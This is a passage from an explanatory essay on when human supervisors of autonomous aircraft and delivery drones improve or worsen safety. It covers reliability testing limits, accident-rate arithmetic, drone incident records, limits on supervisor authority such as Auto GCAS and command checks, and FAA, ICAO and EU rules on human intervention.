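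Stricter targets quickly become impractical to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. The invented fleet's break-even point is much less demanding. But if supervisors' mistakes became ten times less harmful, the break-even point would fall to 0.2 in a million, and the operator would need 15 million accident-free flights to show that the fleet no longer needed supervisors.

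Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only even odds of running another 1,000 without failing. To be confident of a much longer run, that person would need strong reasons to trust the program before the test began.

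Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause errors most often show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so flights before a software update are weaker evidence about flights after it. An operator that ran 3,000 flights a day and updated its software every three months would complete about 270,000 flights on each version. If none crashed, the upper limit on q for that version alone would be 11 in a million.

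Computers can simulate millions of flights much faster than aircraft can fly them. But test results predict real reliability only if the tests are statistically like real use, and a simulator contains only the hazards that engineers put into it. So a lack of simulated crashes is weak evidence that q is below two in a million, although crashes in simulation can show that software is bad. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by testing.

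Measuring r takes even more flights, because only flights heading for an accident provide data. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 such flights. If one flight in a million is heading for an accident, the operator would have to fly about 100 million times and somehow recognise all 100.

Testing the supervisor and the software separately does not show how often both will fail on the same flight. Butler and Finelli illustrate the problem with backup programs. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they share a weakness, they might fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure in either case, so the testers could be wrong about the rate by a factor of 1,000 without knowing it. Similarly, a supervisor's score on simulated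 faults is poor evidence of how they would do on the flights that the software cannot handle.

### Why doesn't a supervised fleet's record give the answer?

Operators already have records of supervised flights, but the accident rate in those records depends on all three unknowns at once:

accidents per flight = q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × h

Very different fleets can therefore have the same record. Each of these has two accidents per million supervised flights:

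| Fleet | q, per million | r | h, per million | Accidents per million without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor software, excellent supervisors | 20 | 0.9 | 0 | 20 |
| At the break-even point | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Excellent software, harmful supervisors | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Without the supervisors, the fleet with poor software would have ten times as many accidents, and the fleet with excellent software would have a tenth as many.

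Investigators can learn something by checking which accidents followed an intervention, but they can't see the accidents that supervisors prevented. When a supervisor diverts an aircraft and it lands safely, the log looks much the same whether the original plan would have ended in a crash or a safe landing, so it gives little evidence of whether the diversion was needed.

Manufacturers' own safety analyses may not fill the gap. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a study for NASA, that the current approach deals with some safety concerns by having the automation hand control to a person. An analysis that stops at the handover does not estimate what would happen if nobody were there to take over.

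### Can operators find out what would have happened?

An operator could replay each intervention in a simulator. Engineers would load the flight's data up to the moment before the supervisor acted and let the software continue on its own. By repeating this with slightly different winds and sensor errors, they could estimate the chance of an accident without the intervention.

The replay depends on the accuracy of the simulator, which probably omits some of the conditions the designers overlooked. In the invented landing, for example, glare hid the stalled fuel truck. If the simulator doesn't reproduce that glare, the simulated aircraft will detect the truck and climb away, and the engineers will classify a real rescue as an unneeded intervention. Replays are therefore likely to undervalue supervisors most in unforeseen situations, where they are supposed to be most useful.

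The software could also keep recording what it would have done after a supervisor overrides it. This works well for a single quick decision, such as whether to break off a landing. But once the aircraft has turned towards another airport, its sensors no longer show the conditions it would have met on the original route. The record also contains only the software's plan, so it can't show whether continuing to the original airport would have ended in a good landing or a crash.

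Operators could use the same method on people. A second supervisor, whose commands were disconnected, would watch live flights while a colleague stayed in charge. If the second supervisor tried to intervene unnecessarily once in 1,000 flights, 100,000 flights would give about 100 examples, enough to estimate the rate fairly well. However, people who know their commands do nothing may issue them more casually, and engineers would still have to estimate how dangerous each command would have been.

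A randomised trial requires no reconstruction. The operator would randomly assign flights to have a supervisor or not, then compare accidents in the two groups. The result would reflect boredom, false alarms and everything else that affects r and h.

The trial would have to be very large. In the invented fleet, if the autonomy alone has 10 accidents per million flights and the supervised fleet has six, each group needs about eight million flights for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the autonomy alone has 1 and the supervised fleet has 1.5, each group needs about 78 million. At 3,000 flights a day across both groups, the smaller trial would take over 14 years and the larger one 143. Near the break-even point, the trial would take too long to be feasible, although the wrong choice there would also cause few extra accidents.

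A trial would be more practical if it instead counted more frequent events, such as hard landings, or varied the number of aircraft per supervisor without ever removing supervisors entirely. But either change would mean testing a slightly different question. For example, supervisors might prevent many hard landings and still cause more crashes than they prevent.

### Is a supervisor worth keeping as insurance?

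Because nobody can measure q exactly, someone might keep a supervisor in case the autonomy is much worse than it seems. Suppose engineers believe that q is one in ten million, far below the invented fleet's break-even point, but accept a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it one in a thousand. In accidents per million flights, the average is

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 10

That is five times the break-even point. A supervisor who rescued half of the failing flights would, on average, prevent five accidents per million flights and cause one. The supervisor would therefore be worth keeping, even though there is a 99% chance that they do more harm than good.

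The calculation changes quickly once the aircraft start flying. In the table below, each flaw has a 1% chance of being present, and the fleet then makes 10,000 unsupervised flights without an accident:

| How often the flaw causes an accident | Average q before, per million | Chance of the flaw afterwards | Average q afterwards, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 flights | 10.1 | 1 in 2 million | 0.1 |
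| Once in 10,000 flights | 1.1 | 0.37% | 0.5 |
| Once in 100,000 flights | 0.2 | 0.91% | 0.2 |

The flights almost rule out the most severe flaw, and about 1,700 of them would have been enough to bring the average below the break-even point. An operator could do much of this testing with supervisors in place. If supervisors rescued half of the affected flights, the flaw would still cause about five accidents in 10,000 flights, so a run without accidents would be very unlikely.

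The same 10,000 flights hardly change the probability that the aircraft has a flaw that causes an accident once in 100,000 flights. But a 1% probability of that flaw was never enough to justify a supervisor. The probability would have to be about 19% to raise the average to two accidents per million flights. Many different rare flaws could add up to the same risk, which is plausible because large systems have contained many rare faults.

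The 1% is also hard to justify. If all n of a developer's past projects have succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini estimate that the next one has an (n + 1) / (n + 2) chance of success. By that formula, a company would need 98 successes in a row to claim a 99% chance for its next aircraft. With fewer, the engineers would have to rely on their own judgement.

The table's figures also hold only if a flaw is equally likely to appear on every flight. Ten thousand flights in a Texas summer don't show how an aircraft handles ice. A flaw that appears only when satellite navigation fails could go unnoticed for millions of flights and then affect every aircraft in the air. This is the strongest form of the insurance argument, but it depends on the supervisor being able to help. If supervisors could rescue only a tenth of the flights hit by the severe flaw, they would prevent about one accident per million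 flights and cause one, so supervision would add no safety overall.

### Would grounding the fleet work better?

If every aircraft has the same flaw, rescuing them one at a time is a poor remedy. After the first accident, the operator can stop all flights until engineers have fixed the cause. A safety manager could order this, or an automatic rule could trigger it, without anyone watching each flight.

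Applied to the severe flaw, with a 1% chance of being present, the averages for the first million flights are:

| Policy | Accidents |
|---|---|
| No supervisor, keep flying | 10 |
| Supervisor, keep flying | 6 |
| Supervisor, ground the fleet after the first accident or rescue | 1.1 |
| No supervisor, ground the fleet after the first accident | 0.1 |

Once the operator is willing to ground the fleet, the supervisor's own mistakes cause more accidents than the flaw does. The figures assume that no other aircraft crashes before the grounding order takes effect and that the fix works.

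Sometimes an operator can act before a customer's delivery goes wrong. In January 2025, Amazon paused drone deliveries for about two months. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that no safety incidents had occurred during deliveries, but that flight data, especially from dusty Phoenix, had led engineers to make changes.

Grounding a fleet can also come too late. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed four minutes apart at a test range in Oregon, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Faulty readings from their lidar, a laser distance sensor, indicated that they had landed, so the software shut down the propellers about 200 feet up. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the official finding attributing the false altitude reading to a recent software update. A supervisor would have had about four seconds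 to save the first drone. A grounding order might not have saved the second either, because a drone already in the air would still have had to land using the faulty software.

In the next case, someone on the ground had a better chance to intervene. On 1 October 2025, an MK30 making deliveries in Tolleson, Arizona, hit a construction crane. NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes official investigations, says a second MK30 hit the same crane while its operator was still assessing the first strike. The collisions were about nine minutes apart. *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, published by Unmanned Airspace, reports that Amazon's ground crew had scanned for obstacles at 6:58 that morning, before workers put up the crane. A supervisor who noticed that the first drone had vanished could have stopped the second, but so could an automatic rule that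 closes a route when a drone disappears from it. Amazon paused its local flights after the crash and said the next day that it would resume them on Friday, two days after the crash, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025).

People may also fail to recognise a shared flaw, or hope that a smaller measure will be enough. Regulators relied on new instructions for pilots after the first 737 MAX crash, and grounded the aircraft only after the second, more than four months later.

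Rare flaws are especially easy to leave in place. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that in November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone in Waco clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery, then landed by itself. A year later, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, another Amazon drone hit a cable in a Detroit suburb, also while climbing away from a delivery. It lost a propeller and came down on a roof. The accidents look alike, but two don't prove a common flaw, and a company that grounded its drones every time one clipped a cable would soon have no service. Federal regulators are investigating the second accident, according to Betz (2026), *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*.

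Grounding aircraft after an accident reveals a flaw is least satisfactory for air taxis, because that accident may kill everyone on board. A supervisor who rescued the flight would save those people and still reveal the flaw. This is a good reason to supervise closely when a new aircraft or a major software update enters service, but a weaker reason to continue after hundreds of thousands of flights.

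### What have operators published?

Zipline has the largest record among the drone companies with published figures here. In May 2026, it reported more than 2.3 million flights with no injuries or deaths. By the 3 / n rule, the upper limit is about 1.3 injury accidents per million flights, which appears to be below the invented fleet's break-even point.

The comparison doesn't work. A drone can crash without injuring anyone, so there could have been many more accidents than injuries. Zipline's *Safety Facts* says staff monitor the flights from a remote centre, so some flights may have avoided accidents because staff intervened. And Scientific American notes that Zipline made its deliveries largely with an earlier fixed-wing aircraft, not the newer model that hovers over suburban gardens.

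If a Zipline drone can't solve a problem in flight, it releases a parachute and floats down. A count of these landings would be much more informative than a count of injuries, especially if it showed how often a person ordered them. Zipline describes the landings but doesn't give a number, and it compares its injury record with that of cars, which, unlike its drones, carry people. DroneXL's *Zipline* (2026) counts two parachute deployments over Texas in six weeks. *Inside Zipline’s Autonomous System*, from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, has "Zero Incidents" in its headline, a claim that depends on what counts as an incident. It also mentions a delivery recently saved by a backup flight computer rather than a supervisor.

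The most relevant number in Zipline's presentation may be the 100 aircraft that one pilot is approved to oversee. That pilot could give each one an average of only 36 seconds of attention per hour. If Zipline made many of its flights at that ratio, the lack of injuries would be fair evidence that its drones don't need close supervision to avoid hurting people, but the presentation doesn't give the number of those flights. Wing, a competitor, lists a ratio of one pilot to 32 aircraft. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* reports that the company sends staff to recover any drone that makes a contingency landing, so Wing presumably has records it could use to count those landings.

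Amazon's record has the opposite gap, since it includes accidents but not the number of flights. Between October 2025 and November 2026, at least five of its delivery drones hit something: two struck the same crane, two struck cables, and one crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. That last crash caused minor damage and a small grass fire, according to OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026). FLYING noted in November 2025 that Amazon had given no delivery total since passing 100 in 2023. Five accidents would be a rate of 50 per million flights if Amazon had made 100,000 flights, but 5 per million if it had made a million. Neither rate would show how many accidents supervisors prevented, because both count only those they didn't prevent.

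Official investigations don't reliably separate the software's errors from people's. In a February 2025 test, an MK30 descended to avoid another drone, hit a cart that staff had deliberately put in its way, took off again unexpectedly and crashed. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes the aircraft doing all this by itself and lists its failure to avoid the cart as the probable cause. But the findings include "Aircraft control - Pilot" under personnel issues. A researcher using that category to count pilot errors would attribute the software's error to a person. Minor events may not be investigated at all. For example, the NTSB declined to investigate the Waco cable strike.

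Air taxis and large autonomous cargo planes haven't yet made enough commercial flights for even these rough calculations. Joby's accident-free flight across the United States, counted as a single trip, rules out only values of q above 95%.

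## Can the supervisor's authority be limited to prevent errors and keep rescues?

An operator that can't tell whether its supervisors do more good than harm can limit what they may do instead of removing them. Some limits can probably stop most harmful commands while allowing most rescues, especially for problems that leave minutes to act. The main risk is that the software enforcing the limit relies on the aircraft's own sensors, which may be what has failed.

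A limit lowers the break-even point if it stops a larger share of the accidents supervisors cause than of their rescues:

new break-even point ≈ old break-even point × (share of harmful commands that still get through) / (share of rescues that still get through)

In the invented fleet, a supervisor rescues half of the failing flights and causes one accident per million flights. The table compares two possible limits. The last two columns give net safety, in accidents per million flights, when the autonomy alone would have 10 accidents per million and when it would have one:

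| Limit | Break-even point, per million | Net safety at 10 | Net safety at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Stops 90% of harmful commands and 10% of rescues | 0.22 | 4.4 | 0.35 |
| Stops 90% of harmful commands and 60% of rescues | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The limit in the last row does more harm than good while the software is poor, because it loses three rescues to prevent 0.9 accidents. Once the autonomy has only one accident per million flights, the same limit turns the supervisor from a net harm into a slight benefit. Operators can therefore set stricter limits as the autonomy improves.

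### Five amounts of authority

Two of the invented flights from earlier show what different limits would do. In one, a fuel truck has stalled on a runway and the aircraft's sensors miss it. In the other, a supervisor believes a false fire warning and lands an air taxi in a car park, where it hits a lamp post.

| What the supervisor may do | Truck on the runway | False fire warning |
|---|---|---|
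| Fly the aircraft by remote control | Can make it climb away | Can land in the car park |
| Choose among manoeuvres the aircraft has checked | Can order a climb | Can land early, but only at a site that passed the check |
| Act only when the aircraft requests help | Gets no request, so the aircraft hits the truck | Gets no request, so the taxi lands normally |
| Divert or ground aircraft, but not steer them | Can divert it, if it breaks off the landing in time | Can send it to another landing pad |
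| Nothing during the flight | The aircraft hits the truck | The taxi lands normally |

Full remote control allows the widest range of rescues. For example, only a supervisor who could set each engine separately could repeat what the United 232 crew did. But it also allows every kind of error, from shutting down the wrong engine to steering into a hill, and the delay on the data link makes fast manoeuvres less likely to work and more dangerous. So h is almost certainly higher than under any other option, and r may be too.

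Remote control can also leave it unclear who is flying. Inagaki describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya, Japan. The pilot had accidentally switched the autopilot to a mode for climbing away from a landing, then tried to land without properly cancelling it. The autopilot countered the pilot's push on the controls as it would a disturbance, and the pilot pushed harder. A supervisor who takes over an aircraft needs to be certain that the autonomous system has disengaged.

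The supervisor might choose from a menu of manoeuvres, such as "break off the landing", "hold here" and "divert to one of these three airports", which the autonomy keeps current and has checked for terrain, traffic and fuel. This should lower h a lot, because the supervisor could still choose an unnecessary manoeuvre but would rarely choose a dangerous one. It lowers r only on flights that need something not on the menu.

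Such flights may be fairly common among real emergencies. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues look at major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and in more than 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. However, a standard response is sometimes enough for an unfamiliar fault. Most of the crews in the Volpe reports ended up diverting, turning back or carrying on, all of which a menu could offer. The menu should also include stopping an automatic procedure, since the Qantas 32 crew helped their aircraft by refusing to move fuel into a leaking wing.

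A supervisor who acts only on request can't interfere with a flight that is going well unless the aircraft sends a needless question. This limit lowers h, though the supervisor can still answer wrongly, as Waymo's remote agent did when misidentifying the school bus in Austin. It also greatly lowers r, because the supervisor can no longer rescue an aircraft whose software hasn't detected a problem.

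Designers also have to choose what happens if nobody answers. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a pipe rupture in a nuclear plant's steam generator. In one design the automation waited for the operator's approval before each action, in another it gave the operator a limited time to veto, and in a third it acted and then informed the operator. The veto design finished the job fastest on average, and the act-then-inform design put the least mental load on the operator. If one person were watching 12 drones in a storm, either of these two designs would keep aircraft from queuing for permission.

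The power to divert or ground aircraft suits slow problems. The supervisor picks a destination and the autonomy works out how to get there, so r stays fairly high for storms and closed airports but falls almost to zero for emergencies that last seconds. Errors also take longer to do harm, which leaves time to reverse them. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that an intervention should change an automated process only temporarily, and that people should be able to end and revise it easily. A diversion fits this well if the supervisor can cancel it while the aircraft still has enough fuel for the original plan. Keeping an aircraft on the ground is safer still, because it avoids the risk of a collision in flight.

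If the supervisor has no role in flight, r and h are both zero, and the fleet has as many accidents as the autonomy alone would have. People can still inspect the aircraft, approve departures and ground the fleet after an accident.

Limiting the supervisor's authority may backfire if the supervisor is still blamed for everything. Neogi and colleagues call this a mismatch between authority and responsibility, and point out that whoever is responsible has to monitor work that someone or something else controls. A supervisor who can only divert aircraft but answers for every landing might divert too many. Neogi and colleagues also find little research on how changing the roles of people and machines affects safety, particularly in unforeseen conditions, so the effects on r and h given here are based mostly on reasoning rather than measurement.

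### Should the software warn or act?

When a person seems to be making a mistake, software can either warn them or step in. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare the two with a probability model of driving. In their first case, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. A warning prevents the accident only if three things happen:

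P(prevented by a warning) = P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver brakes in response)

Automatic braking removes the last step:

P(prevented by automatic braking) = P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver isn't braking)

If the computer detects 95% of dangers and 99% of failures to brake, automatic braking prevents 94% of these accidents. Warnings would prevent only 52% if drivers responded to them about 55% of the time, the rate at which European pilots responded to collision advisories.

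The disadvantage of automatic braking is that it does more harm than a warning when the computer wrongly detects a danger, because another car may hit the braking car from behind. The two kinds of false alarm are equally likely in the model. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the computer could make fewer such mistakes by waiting as long as possible to collect more information. Automatic braking can wait longer than a warning, which becomes less useful with delay because the driver needs time to react.

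Their second case is closer to a supervisor's erroneous intervention. A driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer can warn the driver or resist the lane change. Under hard protection, it ignores the steering input for a while, and the driver can't override it. Under soft protection, it makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can still change lanes by using more force.

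Hard protection prevents the accident whenever the computer detects both the lane change and the danger. For soft protection, the model multiplies the probability of that detection by the chance that the driver abandons the lane change when they feel resistance. Hard protection therefore prevents the most accidents. But if the computer is wrong and the lane is clear, hard protection blocks a safe manoeuvre, while soft protection only makes it harder to perform.

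People seem to mind being stopped more than being helped. Inagaki and Sheridan describe driving-simulator experiments in which the computer never made a mistake. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a system that blocked lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Supervisors may feel the same about software that rejects their commands, especially if it is sometimes wrong.

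### Who should decide to abandon a take-off?

Authority can also change from moment to moment. In a 2000 paper on engine failures during take-off, Inagaki models the expected losses from wrong and late decisions and proves that neither the pilot nor the machine should always decide whether to stop or continue.

Far below V1, the decision speed, the pilot should decide whether to abort the takeoff, because hesitating at low speed uses little runway. Very close to V1, hesitation can use up the remaining runway, so if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed, the computer should decide. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation.

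A clearer display helps pilots decide whether to abort a takeoff, but apparently not enough. Pilots who see "Engine failure" have to remember that it means "stop" before V1 and "go" afterwards, so Inagaki suggests displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. But in experiments that Inagaki and two colleagues published in 1999, improving the display alone did not make decisions as accurate as letting authority pass between person and computer.

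A remote supervisor could be allowed to stop a take-off only at low speed. Only about 2% of rejected take-offs begin above 120 knots, so a cut-off at that speed would very rarely block the supervisor's command. It would probably prevent most of the overruns that supervisors could cause. However, a supervisor who saw another aircraft entering the runway could no longer stop a fast take-off, even if the autonomous system had missed the other aircraft.

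### Software that overrules fighter pilots

Some fighter jets already carry software that takes control from the pilot. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which entered service on the F-16 in late 2014. It protects pilots who lose consciousness in tight turns, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

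The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then hands back control.

Engineers worked hard to stop the collision avoidance software from acting too early. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. This showed how long the software had to wait for pilots not to consider its pull-up a nuisance. The software has to act between that point and the last moment when the hardest pull-up would still clear the ground, a period called the "nuisance budget".

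Waiting this long helps the software avoid blocking correct actions, because a pilot with a workable plan would nearly always have pulled up already. The software therefore mostly overrules pilots whose plan has failed or who have none. The delay does reduce the safety margin somewhat. Lyons and colleagues put the design target at preventing up to 98% of recorded crashes.

The design requirements have the same priorities. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro lists them in order as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". The first means that the software must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed its limits or enter a dangerous situation. Preventing collisions, the purpose of the whole system, comes last. A supervisor following this ranking would put avoiding new accidents first, leaving normal flights alone second and attempting rescues third. This order is sensible when nearly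 every flight is safe.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with 12 saves, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli division still gave those totals, as minimums, in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). But The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) had already counted 12 F-16s, so the company's figure may be out of date.

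The Air Force also counts three saved F-22s, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* attributes the difference partly to conflicting reviews within the Defense Department and partly to the F-22's simpler software, which uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map. In one disputed case, in 2016, a disoriented pilot was descending fast over the Gulf of Mexico when an alert sounded at 1,540 feet. The warning was enough for the pilot to recover without automatic help.

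A warning would have been useless in two other cases. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes F-16 pilots who lost consciousness on separate flights in 2020. Both regained consciousness during the automatic pull-up and helped with it, but the Air Force concluded that they would have acted too late on their own. In Inagaki and Sheridan's equation, the chance of responding to a warning was close to zero.

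These cases are unusually good evidence of rescues, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive. There is less evidence about harm. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. By the 3 / n rule, this suggests a failure rate below about 0.2% in similar conditions, but it doesn't show how often the software acts needlessly in service. None of these accounts includes the number of needless pull-ups or of crashes the system failed to prevent, so we can't calculate its net effect on safety.

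Auto GCAS is a soft protection, because the pilot can override it or switch it off. Its task is also easier than checking a supervisor's commands would be. It deals with fixed terrain that engineers can map in advance, while software that checks commands would have to account for moving hazards such as other aircraft, storms and fuel trucks.

### Could software reject a supervisor's dangerous commands?

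Before executing a supervisor's command, the autonomous software could calculate the resulting flight path and check it against terrain, traffic, fuel and the aircraft's physical limits. If the path failed, the software could reject the command, display the reason and offer the nearest safe alternative. The simplest version is a geofence, a boundary that a drone won't cross whatever the supervisor orders.

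Such a check would catch some errors that are easy to make at a keyboard. Inagaki describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg, France, in the early 1990s. The pilots wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and descended at 3,300 feet per minute. At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 800 feet per minute. Software that compared the resulting path with a terrain map could have rejected the command.

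Other checks only compare commands with each other, so they need no terrain data. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a ground-proximity warning by applying full thrust and climbing, but forgot to retract the speed brakes, the wing panels they had extended to descend. The aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine why anyone would want full thrust and speed brakes together.

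The main objection is that a limit that blocks wrong commands will also block right ones when the aircraft's model of its surroundings is wrong, which is when it is most likely to need a rescue. How serious this is depends on what the software checks. If it rejects any command it rates worse than its own plan, the supervisor can't make the aircraft climb to avoid the fuel truck, because the software detects a clear runway and no reason to climb. The climb goes through if the software rejects only commands it rates as dangerous, because the sky above the runway is clear.

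Checking commands only for danger still fails when the software detects a danger that isn't there. The two Amazon drones that shut down their propellers 200 feet up had false readings indicating they had landed. A check using those readings might have blocked an order to restart the propellers as unsafe on the ground. On the 737 MAX, a limit on raising the nose that relied on the faulty sensor would have blocked the pilots' correct response.

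Tests on ordinary flights would underestimate this problem. Inagaki and Sheridan's model uses a single probability that the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, but that probability could be hundreds of times higher when an aircraft has a broken sensor. For example, a check might wrongly reject one command in 1,000 on normal flights but half of all commands on flights with false sensor readings.

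Suppose such readings affect 40% of the flights heading for an accident. The check then blocks 20% of rescues, which lowers r in the invented fleet from 0.5 to 0.4. If it also blocks 90% of the commands that would cause accidents, h falls from 1 to 0.1 per million, and the break-even point from 2 to 0.25. The check improves safety overall as long as the autonomy alone would have fewer than nine accidents per million flights. The objection is correct that on some flights people would die because software refused the right command, but on these numbers that is not a good reason to leave commands unchecked on a reliable aircraft.

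The objection would be much stronger if false sensor readings caused nearly all of the remaining accidents, which could happen as engineers fix the other causes. The check would raise the break-even point if it blocked a larger share of rescues than of errors. Giving the check its own sensors would help, provided they didn't fail in the same conditions as the main ones.

Supervisors may also become careless if they expect the software to catch their mistakes. Lyons and colleagues similarly worry that fighter pilots might fly more aggressively if they believe Auto GCAS will always save them. If supervisors sent twice as many dangerous commands and the check stopped 90% of them, h would fall by 80% instead of 90%, which is still a large improvement.

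Another remedy is to let the supervisor override the software's refusal, as with soft protection. A supervisor who has just heard a driver on the radio would probably insist, while one reacting to a red light might reconsider. But people can be confident and wrong, like the TransAsia captain who shut down the working engine. When there is time, the operator could require a second supervisor to approve the override, ideally after checking the evidence independently. That might take a minute or two, which is acceptable for choosing an airport but far too long for a command that has to work within seconds. For those commands, the designers have to decide in advance whether the person or the software prevails.

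## What do aviation rules require of human intervention, and why?

Software that can refuse a supervisor's command is hard to reconcile with aviation law, which has long given one person the final say over each flight. Under US rules for ordinary aircraft, that person is the pilot in command. Regulators disagree about how much of the role a person must keep when nobody is on board. International standards still require a remote pilot. The FAA has proposed letting some drones fly without anyone monitoring them, and European law already allows flights in which no pilot can intervene, if an authority approves the operation.

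| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Must a person be able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's Part 108, for drones flown out of sight | Proposed | Only if the manufacturer's instructions call for a flight coordinator |
| ICAO's Annex 6, Part IV, for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft | Applicable since 26 November 2026 | Yes |
| EU drone regulation 2019/947 | In force | Yes for simple flights, but not always for flights that need approval |
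| European guidance on AI in aviation | Not binding | Yes, for the kinds of AI covered so far |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but not directly applicable to drones | Yes, for the high-risk systems it covers |

### The American proposal

Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds and flying no higher than 400 feet. These drones could not carry people, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), so the rule would apply to delivery drones but not air taxis. The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. The White House was still reviewing it on 3 December, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

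The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs at larger operators. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of all flights, while flight coordinators would watch the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. But DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025), which quotes the proposed rule at length, says an operator would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one. If the FAA accepted instructions without that requirement, the drone could fly with nobody monitoring it.

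The proposal also limits what a coordinator could do. The coordinator could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen to send simple commands, such as a new speed, altitude or heading, but manufacturers could not provide a joystick. This is a large change from Part 107, the existing rule for small drones, which requires a remote pilot to be able to direct the aircraft.

DroneXL quotes the FAA as explaining that drone companies increasingly rely on technology instead of human intervention, partly because nobody on board can take charge. This may be true of the industry, but it isn't evidence that a drone is safer without a person at the controls.

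The rule could produce some of the missing evidence, because operators would have to report flight hours, unplanned and precautionary landings, and losses of control. But the fact sheet doesn't list coordinators' interventions among the required reports, and without them the reports would provide little information about r or h.

### The international standards

ICAO's new standards are stricter and, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, became applicable on 26 November 2026. ICAO requires operators to hold a special certificate, similar to an airline's, and has a separate framework for licensing remote pilots.

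ICAO's Circular 328, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), explains why ICAO requires a pilot. It reserves "autonomous" for aircraft that don't allow a pilot to intervene, so most aircraft that companies now call autonomous would not qualify. ICAO left truly autonomous aircraft out of its plans because it considered the remote pilot essential to safe and predictable operation alongside other aircraft and with air traffic control. That was a reasonable assumption in 2011, when civil drones could do little by themselves, but ICAO didn't support it by comparing accident rates with and without a pilot.

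Article 8 of the underlying treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention, forbids flying a pilotless aircraft over another country without that country's special permission. It also obliges governments to control such flights so that they don't endanger civil aircraft, but doesn't specify whether a person or a machine should control them. According to Thome (2026), in *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation*, ICAO's Legal Committee confirmed in October 2026 that ICAO needs to keep working on how the treaty applies to aircraft with no pilot on board. The committee wants to avoid a patchwork of national rules.

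### The European rules

The EU's drone regulation, much like ICAO, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. It excludes such flights from its "open" category, which covers simple, low-risk flights that need no approval. In the "specific" category, an operator assesses the risks and applies for authorisation. If there is no remote pilot, the operator has to show who or what will perform the pilot's duties. Drones that carry passengers need full certification.

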